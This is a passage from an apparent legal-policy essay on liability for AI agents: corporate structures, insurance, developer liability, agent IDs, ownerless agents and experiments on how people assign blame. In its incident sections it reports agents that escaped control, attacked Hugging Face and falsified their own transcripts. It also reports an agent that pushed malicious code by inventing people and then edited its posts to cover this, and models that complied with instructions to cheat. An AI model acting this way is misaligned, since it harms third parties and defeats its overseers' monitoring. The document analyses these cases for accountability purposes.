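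The decision lowered the risk for parents in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference as a natural experiment. They had data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, about half of them in each group, and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the decision, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution did not come from business growth. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection matters most.

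The plants reported their own emissions, and another federal statute still regulated waste at working sites, which may have kept the effect small. Still, the parents were deciding how carefully their subsidiaries should behave, as the wholesaler would be. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a more dramatic finding, that an additional layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. This finding is weaker, because groups with dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers.

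Businesses can also move dangerous work out of the corporate group. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, suspected that large firms were handing dangerous tasks to small ones, which might no longer exist by the time workers fell ill. They analysed the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. According to Hansmann and Kraakman's summary, the number of small firms grew noticeably faster in hazardous industries than the general trend would predict, though Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many were subsidiaries.

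Ringleb and Wiggins concluded from this that tort liability may be a poor way to control such hazards, but Hansmann and Kraakman replied that one might just as easily blame limited liability. Evidence from state laws on hazardous waste gives some support to each view. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in the riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Liability therefore does seem to make businesses more careful, except those too small to be deterred by it.

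### Should shareholders pay the victims?

Hansmann and Kraakman would end limited liability for torts but keep it for contracts, since lenders and suppliers can charge more or ask for security when they deal with a risky company. Shareholders would owe any damages the company could not pay, in proportion to their holdings. If a company owed victims $10 million more than it had, someone with 1 per cent of its shares would owe $100,000. That sum would not depend on how rich the other shareholders were, so investors could still trade shares without investigating one another. They argued that defenders of limited liability for torts now had to justify it, though they did not claim to have proved that the change would be worthwhile.

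The law professor Joseph Grundfest replied that the rule would achieve little because shares in dangerous companies would end up with people whom courts could not reach. Some would live abroad, others would own too little to be worth suing, and companies could raise money by selling convertible bonds instead of shares. Another law professor, Janet Cooper Alexander, argued that individual states lacked the jurisdiction to collect from shareholders across the country, but that Congress could set up a workable system.

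Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, answered that a federal statute could bring all the claims into one court and charge the cost of collection to shareholders who refused to pay. They added that judges could treat convertible bonds as shares when a company had used them to evade liability. For dangerous industries, they suggested requiring investors within reach of American courts to hold perhaps 60 per cent of the shares, unless the company bought a lot of insurance. Their view has partial support from a 1944 case in which the Supreme Court enforced the old double liability for bank shares against the shareholders of a bank's holding company, who apparently numbered several thousand.

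Akey and Appel mention three chemical and mining companies that faced claims of between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion for cleaning up waste sites. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of what it had claimed. These cases are one answer to another defence of limited liability, which is that few victims go unpaid because large companies usually pay or have insurance.

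Most of Grundfest's and Alexander's objections concern companies with thousands of investors. The wholesaler is the only shareholder of its purchasing subsidiary, is easy to find, and has $30 million. Even Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two prominent defenders of limited liability, accepted that many of its benefits do not extend to a parent and its subsidiary. The case for making a parent pay for its AI subsidiary's torts is therefore much stronger than the case for making every small investor pay. The rule stops working for the florist with $40,000, because an owner with unlimited liability can still go bankrupt.

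LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, proposes making whoever controlled a business at the time of a wrongful act liable for its torts, whether or not they own shares. A victim could usually enforce this in one lawsuit. LoPucki cites an estimate that shifting risk to outsiders costs the American economy 20 per cent of GDP, far more than the pollution studies could support. AI companies pose a more specific difficulty because the proposal depends on who actually exercised control. An owner who had left every decision to software would argue that it had controlled nothing. An earlier version by the law professor Nina Mendelson would weaken that argument, because it depended on who was able to exercise control, and the owner could have done so.

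### Companies that cost nothing to copy

Carlton had to buy a taxi, a licence and insurance each time he expanded his fleet. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modelled what happens when such costs nearly vanish. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises the work. Zucca treats legal personality for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks when owners and developers would still take enough care.

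An owner can weaken a capital requirement by splitting an AI business into many small entities. Suppose a law requires each company to hold capital equal to a tenth of what it buys in a year, and the wholesaler's agents buy $20 million of stock. A single purchasing company would need $2 million, all of which the rival could reach. If the wholesaler used a hundred equal companies instead, each would hold $20,000, and the rival could collect only from the company whose agent had sent the forgeries. Zucca finds that owners keep most of this protection even when each entity combines a few of the pieces. If each company had to be five times as large, the rival could reach $100,000, and 95 per cent of the total $2 million would still be safe from it.

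Hansmann and Kraakman noted in a footnote that their taxi example would change if the owner could split the business at no cost. The owner would then no longer have a reason to keep the whole business small, so it might grow too large.

Zucca's other problem is that many AI entities run on the same model. Suppose a thousand purchasing companies each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $6 million loss. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see twenty, so premiums of a little over $60,000 per company would cover them. If one flaw in the model causes all the losses, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then a thousand in one year. The average yearly loss is the same, but no ordinary pool of premiums could cover $6 billion at once.

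### Capital, insurance and developer liability

A minimum capital rule would change behaviour only if the minimum were very high. On the earlier figures, a company needs more than $4 million at stake before it will pay someone to check its agent's messages, and a florist could never raise that. The money a company held when it registered may also be gone by the time harm occurs. American states have largely dropped such requirements for ordinary companies. Zucca would address splitting by adding together the liability of all entities under common control. That would restore the $2 million in the example, but the rival could reach the wholesaler's own money only if the law counted the parent as part of the group.

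Compulsory insurance suits small businesses better, because the florist can afford a premium but not a $6 million reserve. It can also restore the incentive that limited liability removes. If an insurer charges $30,000 less to a company that has an employee approve its agent's messages, the company will spend the $20,000 to do so. This works only if the insurer can check that the employee reads the messages, and only if the required cover is close to the possible loss. New York's $10,000 minimum was not close to Walkovszky's loss. Alexander and colleagues warn that pairing AI personhood with safeguards such as mandatory insurance would require substantial changes to existing law.

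Neither measure deals with a flaw that a thousand companies share, because only the developer can repair the model. Zucca argues that under current rules, developers bear a small fraction of the harm that defects in their models cause. He compares developers to banks that package loans and sell them to investors. The victims are like those investors, except that they never agreed to invest and cannot set a price for the risk. Financial rules require such a bank to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, and Zucca concludes that a developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it would have to bear the full harm.

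The example of the thousand purchasing companies shows why 5 per cent is too little. Their expected harm is $60 million a year, but with $200,000 each they would pay only $2 million of it. A laboratory responsible for 5 per cent of the remaining $58 million would expect to pay $2.9 million. Safety work that halved the risk would save the laboratory $1.45 million a year, so it would refuse to spend $2 million on that work, even though the work would prevent $30 million of harm. If the laboratory were responsible for the whole $58 million, the same work would save it $29 million.

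The laboratory would also need money to pay for a disaster, and Zucca warns against copying the capital rules for insurers. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. Such a rule may require no capital for a shared failure with a yearly chance of one in 250. A laboratory that cut the chance to one in 500 would then hold the same capital as before, so the rule would not reward the improvement.

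Developer liability also has a weakness in the purchasing case, because the parties would disagree about whether the model was defective. The laboratory would say that its model did what the wholesaler asked and that nobody had supervised it. The wholesaler would say that a sound model does not impersonate people to obtain stock. If only the laboratory were liable, the wholesaler would have no reason to pay for approvals, and the rival would have to win a technical argument about training before it could collect. If the wholesaler and the laboratory each owed the rival the full amount, the rival could collect first and the other two could settle that argument afterward.

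## Can the people behind an AI agent always be found?

Making the wholesaler and the laboratory both liable helps the rival only if it can find out that they were behind the forged messages. It might have only an email address to start from. American courts often let a claimant sue an unknown defendant as John Doe, a name English lawyers once gave to invented tenants. The rival could then ask a judge to order the email provider to reveal who opened the account. The provider might name a hosting company, which might name the wholesaler. But the search could also end at a stolen payment card or a foreign company that ignores the order.

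Arbel and colleagues cite the law professor Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI systems cause injuries. On that view, an unidentified owner is a problem for investigators, much like an unidentified burglar. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues raise a larger problem by distinguishing AI agents whose principal is hidden from agents that have no principal at all. Investigators could not find a principal for the second kind, even with good records.

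### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test. It intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

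OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agent that attacked Hugging Face, so there was only one company to find, but finding it still took days. According to KQED, the attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that someone had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

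Identifying OpenAI did not require working out which agent was responsible, which would have been hard because the agents ran on several models and divided up the work. The agent that set up the main message board designated another agent as its successor. While active, the successor sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that originated with it. A court that wanted to penalise the guilty agent, as Arbel and colleagues' concept of thick identity requires, would have had to choose between this organiser, the 700 attackers and the models they ran on. They all had the same thin identity, which is the link to a human or company.

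The records were less reliable than a court would want. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Mukherjee and Chang's method, which looks for evidence about a developer in an agent's logs, would need copies of those logs that the agent could not alter.

OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days, and they received about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded other incidents, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

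California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have told some affected organisations privately, since it gave the state redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about security incidents. An organisation that received no message and found only strange traffic on its network might not know whom to ask.

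### The test at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later that month with models it had not developed itself. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

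AISI was the deployer. It had set the task, allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. AISI then told GitHub, which hosted the project, and helped it notify the users the agent had contacted. It also accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

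The maintainer could not have learned any of this from the messages, which came from fake identities. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. GitHub could have closed the accounts, but that would not have revealed who was running the agent.

Accounts can also point to the wrong deployer. One agent left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, and later agents in the same exercise reused them. All of these agents were AISI's, so there was no confusion about who was responsible. If another organisation's agent had used the accounts, an investigator might have traced its actions to AISI.

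If the malicious code had caused damage, a victim's lawyer would probably have argued first that AISI never told the agent to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to keep their behaviour in line with human intentions, needed such an instruction. The victim would have had a stronger argument that AISI should have restricted internet access and watched the runs as they happened, because AISI concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. AISI could have replied that Anthropic should have trained the model not to attack strangers. The victim would have had two identifiable organisations to sue.

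### California's theory of the attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and alleges that it was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Since this theory treats OpenAI's own conduct as the wrong, the state does not have to argue that the agents intended anything, committed a tort or resembled employees.

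California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Other states had already taken a similar position. The Iowa Attorney General, part of a coalition of states that demanded answers from OpenAI, accused the company of letting "its powerful tool" attack another company's network.

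California relies on two bodies of law. One is its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. This claim does not depend on whether the hacking counts as OpenAI's act, because the company made the statements itself.

The state also alleges a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. The court did not require proof of whose paint was in which house. California might similarly argue that it does not have to prove which of OpenAI's agents did what.

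*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply may make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk, since the whole industry has identified it. It could also help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

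If the state wins, OpenAI might owe little in penalties. The state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000. If the judge counted each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, they would come to $3.5 million. The total could be much higher if the judge counted every person OpenAI misled. The state's requests for court-ordered changes and for any profits from the alleged violations may matter more than the penalties.

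Hugging Face would receive none of the penalties and would have to sue separately for damages. It could at least name a defendant, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own.

### Dogs, wolves and a digital collar

Boddy and colleagues base their approach to agents without an acknowledged owner on the Charter of the Forest, which the English crown issued in 1217, and related laws. They sort AI agents the way medieval law sorted canines, by how dangerous they are and whether they belong to someone. Farrar describes the same framework, with examples, in an article about the work of Jordi Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues.

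| | Someone is answerable | Nobody is clearly answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses wrong legal advice | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

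The medieval rules for dogs applied to their owners. People living in the royal forest could keep dogs, but each dog had to have three claws cut from a forefoot so that it could not chase the king's deer. Anyone whose dog still had its claws paid three shillings. Wolves had no owners to fine, so people hunted them until none were left in England.

The Hugging Face attack, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf scenario, fits the pit bull better because the agents belonged to a rich company that could be sued. The agents had escaped the company's control, but that need not end its responsibility. Under the British Animals Act 1971, someone who loses or gives up an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI agents and to any further agents they create. If the wholesaler abandoned its purchasing agent and the agent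 forged the cancellations a month later, the wholesaler would still count as its keeper. The wolf scenario would then cover only agents whose last keeper had died, been dissolved or hidden successfully.

For agents with owners, Boddy and colleagues propose a "digital collar", an identification system that shows what an agent can do and who is responsible for it.

### What agent IDs can do

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a similar system that would give an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, and an investigator could use it to find out whom to contact after an incident. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile for systems that handle money or contact real people. Arbel and colleagues accept that such proposals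 could provide thin identity, but not thick identity.

Payment companies have a commercial reason to build something like this. In October 2025, Visa announced a protocol that lets a merchant check a shopping agent's digital signature and confirm that Visa has approved the agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards, started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. That month, it also asked for comments on how organisations should identify their agents and control what each one may do. That work mainly concerns businesses tracking agents they already know about, which is easier than identifying a stranger's agent.

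Businesses that deal with AI agents often get less information than these proposals would give them. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents by academic researchers, found that most agents had no documented practice of disclosing to outsiders that they were dealing with software. Someone who doesn't know that a message came from an AI agent has no reason to look for the agent's ID.

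The main weakness of the digital collar is that an email without an agent ID looks like any other email from a person, whereas a car without a number plate attracts attention. The purchasing agent posed as a human employee, and AISI's test agent posed as several human programmers. A supplier could protect itself only by asking every customer to prove who they were before it accepted a cancellation. That is reasonable for large orders, but identity checks would be a heavy burden on an open-source project, where many volunteers have good reasons to contribute under made-up names.

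Investigators may do better to start with the companies that run the models. A company that sells access to a model online normally knows which customer paid, and can match a forged message to that customer if it keeps the right records. Nobody has such records for a model that someone downloaded and ran on their own computer.

### Would an ownerless agent choose to register?

Boddy and colleagues propose incorporating agents that have no identifiable principal. Each agent would get a legal identity, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. They think such agents may choose to incorporate, because unregistered agents would have restricted network access.

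Incorporation would have to be worth the cost to the agent. Suppose an ownerless agent earns $50,000 a year from customers who don't ask who owns it, and would earn $80,000 if it incorporated, because banks and larger businesses would then deal with it. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $6 million loss, insurance would cost at least $6,000 a year. That would leave up to $74,000, so an agent that wanted money would incorporate. If the chance were one in a hundred, insurance would cost at least $60,000, leaving no more than $20,000. The more dangerous agent would therefore stay unincorporated unless network restrictions cut its earnings below that amount.

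Such restrictions would be hard to enforce. Internet companies in many countries would have to check every customer, and an agent could get around the restrictions by using a human accomplice's account or a stolen one. Agents have already invented human identities to help them complete tasks.

The agent would also need goals that last long enough to make registration worthwhile. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score on a test that would be over within days, and a bank account and a good reputation would not have helped them. An agent built to run a business for years might value both.

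Human owners could also abuse the system. The wholesaler could hide its connection to the purchasing agent, let the agent register as ownerless with $200,000 of assets, and collect the profits through another company. The rival would be no better off than if the wholesaler had used an ordinary subsidiary. To prevent this, a registrar would have to investigate who had controlled the agent and who received its earnings. The last keeper would also have to remain legally liable if identified later.

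### Paying victims when the search fails

Nobody has published a reliable count of untraceable AI agents. The number would be hard to estimate, because an agent with a well-hidden owner looks the same from outside as an agent with no owner. Many victims may also not realise that an AI agent was involved. The Hugging Face and AISI incidents show that agents can act for days without their deployer's knowledge, but both agents had owners. These incidents are weak evidence for creating a new kind of legal person, and better evidence for requiring deployers to monitor their agents and report incidents to the people affected.

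Drivers who flee after an accident cause a similar problem, and Britain deals with it without making cars legal persons. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. A legislature could set up a comparable fund for AI agents. If deployers paid $100 a year for each of 10,000 purchasing agents, the fund would receive $1 million a year, enough to pay one claim as large as the rival's every six years.

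Careful deployers would pay for harm that others had caused, and the fund would not deter a wholesaler that expected to stay hidden. The fund could partly offset these problems by taking over the rival's claim, continuing the search, and suing the wholesaler if the search succeeded. A fund that handled many cases could do this better than a single victim, because it could notice when several cases led to the same account.

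## Do people take less responsibility when a machine acts for them?

A fund can compensate victims when an owner stays hidden, but critics of AI personhood also worry about owners who are known. They argue that once people treat software as an actor, its users behave worse and outsiders blame the wrong party, no matter who the law says must pay. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill against AI personhood wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Tech Policy Press' *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies* warns that companies may try to avoid liability by claiming that their AI systems are conscious.

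Legal labels may not influence people this much. Masís-Obando (2026) writes in *Why our brains treat AI like people and our laws don't* that Western law inherited a sharp division between persons and things from Rome, but that human minds do not divide the world this way. If people react mainly to how software behaves, changing its legal status may change little.

### Moral outsourcing

In 2018 the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined the phrase "moral outsourcing" for describing AI in human terms in a way that lets companies avoid responsibility for what their technology does. For example, a company that says its agent "went rogue" draws attention away from the staff who decided to release it. In *Debates over AI consciousness are a trap* (2026), an MIT Technology Review article, Chowdhury argues that legal personhood for AI would turn this way of speaking into a legal strategy.

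A company could argue that its AI system was a being and no longer a product, so victims could not sue over a defective product. It could also compare the system to an employee who acted outside the job, since employers are not always liable for such employees. Chowdhury applies this reasoning to the Character.AI lawsuit over a boy's suicide. If the chatbot were a legal person, the company's lawyers could say that it had chosen to ignore its safety rules.

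Neither argument would succeed automatically. A legislature that made AI systems legal persons could still keep their makers liable for defects. The London bus company lost its case in 1862 even though its driver had disobeyed written instructions. But a grieving parent would have to pay lawyers to defeat both arguments.

Chowdhury's older claim, about language, is partly psychological, so experiments can test it. Economists had already studied what happens when people hand an unpleasant decision to another person.

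### Delegating an unfair decision

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with someone else, or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels they are only carrying out orders.

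In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people blame someone less for an unfair decision if that person let someone else make it. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could either choose how to divide 20 points or let the second player choose. The points could be divided equally, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the two receivers. A receiver could then give up one point to take away up to seven points from the others.

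First players who chose the unfair division themselves received an average penalty of 4.27 points. If they delegated and the second player chose it, the first player's penalty averaged 1.31 points and the second player's 3.96. First players seem to have expected this, since only 17 per cent delegated when the receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56 per cent when they could. These percentages come from only about 35 first players in each version. But when other students played ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and the receivers did not learn to punish it more.

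In another version, the first player could delegate the choice to a die that had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair division. When the die chose unfairly, the first player's penalty averaged 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when the first player made the unfair choice in person. Delegating to a die therefore reduced the penalty by about 36 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent for delegating to a human.

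An AI agent falls somewhere between a die and another student in how much it resembles a person. These results suggest that the rival's managers, or a jury, would blame the wholesaler much less if they thought of the purchasing agent as a colleague of the wholesaler's staff than if they thought of it as a machine. The experiment did not include any AI, so this is a guess. It also let receivers punish whomever they liked, whereas a court that applies vicarious liability makes the employer pay even if everyone mainly blames the employee.

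Having someone else announce a decision does not always shift the blame. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce some of the unfair decisions. When it was possible to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more if the spokesperson announced the decision than if the decision maker did. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news.

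### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested delegation to machines directly. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

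| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues explain that people can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, as they would have to if they wrote "report a six when I roll a one".

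Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell among people who had to write exact rules, which the researchers had not expected. The dial's seven settings also gave participants more ways to cheat a little than the three sets of examples did, although the main results held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. The study measured cheating more successfully than feelings of responsibility, because the researchers found no clear pattern in participants' answers about their moral emotions.

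People also do not necessarily ask machines to cheat more often than they ask humans. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. They reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no significant difference between the two kinds of agent. In a fourth study, a tax on earnings went to the Red Cross. Participants wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income on average and AI agents to declare 82.9 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference. No participant used the dial to instruct a human agent, so a vague order to an employee might encourage cheating just as much.

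Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95 per cent of such instructions in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But a company that replaces a buyer with software loses an employee who might have refused to cheat.

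The wholesaler's instruction to "secure scarce stock" resembles the dial because it sets a goal without saying how to reach it. But participants who chose maximum profit could easily work out that the machine would lie, while the managers may never have thought of forged emails. A court applying the test from *Quoine* would have trouble telling whether the managers honestly overlooked that possibility or found it convenient not to consider it. Köbis and colleagues recommend against instruction methods that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do.

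### Whom observers blame

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human who had caused the harm, either under supervision or autonomously. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54.

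On average, these participants doubted that punishing the machine would deter it or satisfy the desire for retribution, although they thought it could learn from its mistakes. They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine could not pay damages. The philosopher John Danaher predicted part of this conflict in 2016. He used the term "retribution gap" for situations in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but no suitable one exists.

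Participants who wanted to punish the machine also held its makers and other associated people responsible. When they read that the machine was completely autonomous, they blamed its supervisor less but the other associated parties more. By analogy, the wholesaler might receive less blame if it called its purchasing agent autonomous, but the software firm would not.

Later research has not settled whether people blame a developer less when they blame its AI system more. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) lists this as an open question, along with whether companies could deliberately use humanlike design to direct blame. In hypothetical cases in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), blame for the human user and the AI system changed significantly with the circumstances, while blame for the developer did not. Lima and colleagues cite an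 experiment in which people gave an AI system more responsibility for a painting when the system was described as a humanlike agent instead of a tool. That experiment supports Chowdhury's claim that language can direct responsibility towards software, but there is weaker support for the claim that the company then receives less.

### Mock jurors and an AI that cannot be at fault

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, addressed the question of legal status more directly. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, its user and the system. The researchers then told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide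 the fault again.

In the first round, 36 per cent of the participants who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One assigned it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Participants who credited everyday AI systems with more ability to plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the system in the case. This is some evidence against the idea that people blame software because they mistake it for a person, although the researchers did not vary how humanlike the system seemed.

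In the second round, one juror wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Most jurors did not fully follow this principle. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, jurors shifted some of its share of the blame to the victim, the user or both. Many of these jurors had increased everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 judgments the victim or user received more than a proportional increase.

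Three jurors in the manuscript case started with the same percentages but revised them differently. The table applies their answers to a hypothetical loss of $100,000, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Victim can collect | If the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $75,000 | $40,000 |
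| First juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second juror's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | None | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | None | $75,000 | $30,000 |

Under the third juror's division of blame, the victim gains nothing from the rule that software cannot be at fault, and would collect $10,000 less than before if the user could not pay. This is a problem for the instrument view, whose supporters expect the AI system's share of the blame to return to the people in control.

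Still, the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about legal personhood. Some jurors may have changed their minds just because the researchers asked again. The researchers also did not tell any group that the AI system was a legal person, so the experiment cannot show whether victims would do better or worse if AI systems had that status.

In a third round, a calculator showed the jurors how their percentages would affect compensation. Some jurors also learned about rules under which a small change in fault could bar the victim from recovering anything or make one defendant liable for everything. Even then, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold for such a result. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims. Under that rule,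 the third juror's victim could collect the full $75,000 from the company, but could not recover compensation for the extra 15 per cent of the blame that the juror had moved to the victim.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the nearest human takes too much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

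On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but her phone was streaming a television show. The car's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking system.

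The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A prosecutor in one county found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

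Vasquez was partly at fault, since she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had chosen the software, disabled the emergency braking and reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber paid Herzberg's family a settlement, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

Oexl and Grossman (2013) found a similar pattern when an intermediary has even less control. They gave some intermediaries a choice between two unfair outcomes. Other participants punished these intermediaries more than they did when the decision maker chose an unfair outcome directly, although the intermediaries could not make the outcome fair. The selfish decision makers who delegated the choice were punished less and earned more. The evidence on automated cars is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less when both it and a human driver made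 mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more.

The wholesaler could create a crumple zone by having an employee approve its agent's messages. If the agent wrote 1,000 messages in an eight-hour day, the employee would have less than 29 seconds to check each one. If a forgery got through, the wholesaler could dismiss the employee for carelessness and keep the same quota. The rival could still sue the wholesaler for its employee's negligence, but the manager who set the quota might face no consequences.

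### How blame could affect the rival's damages

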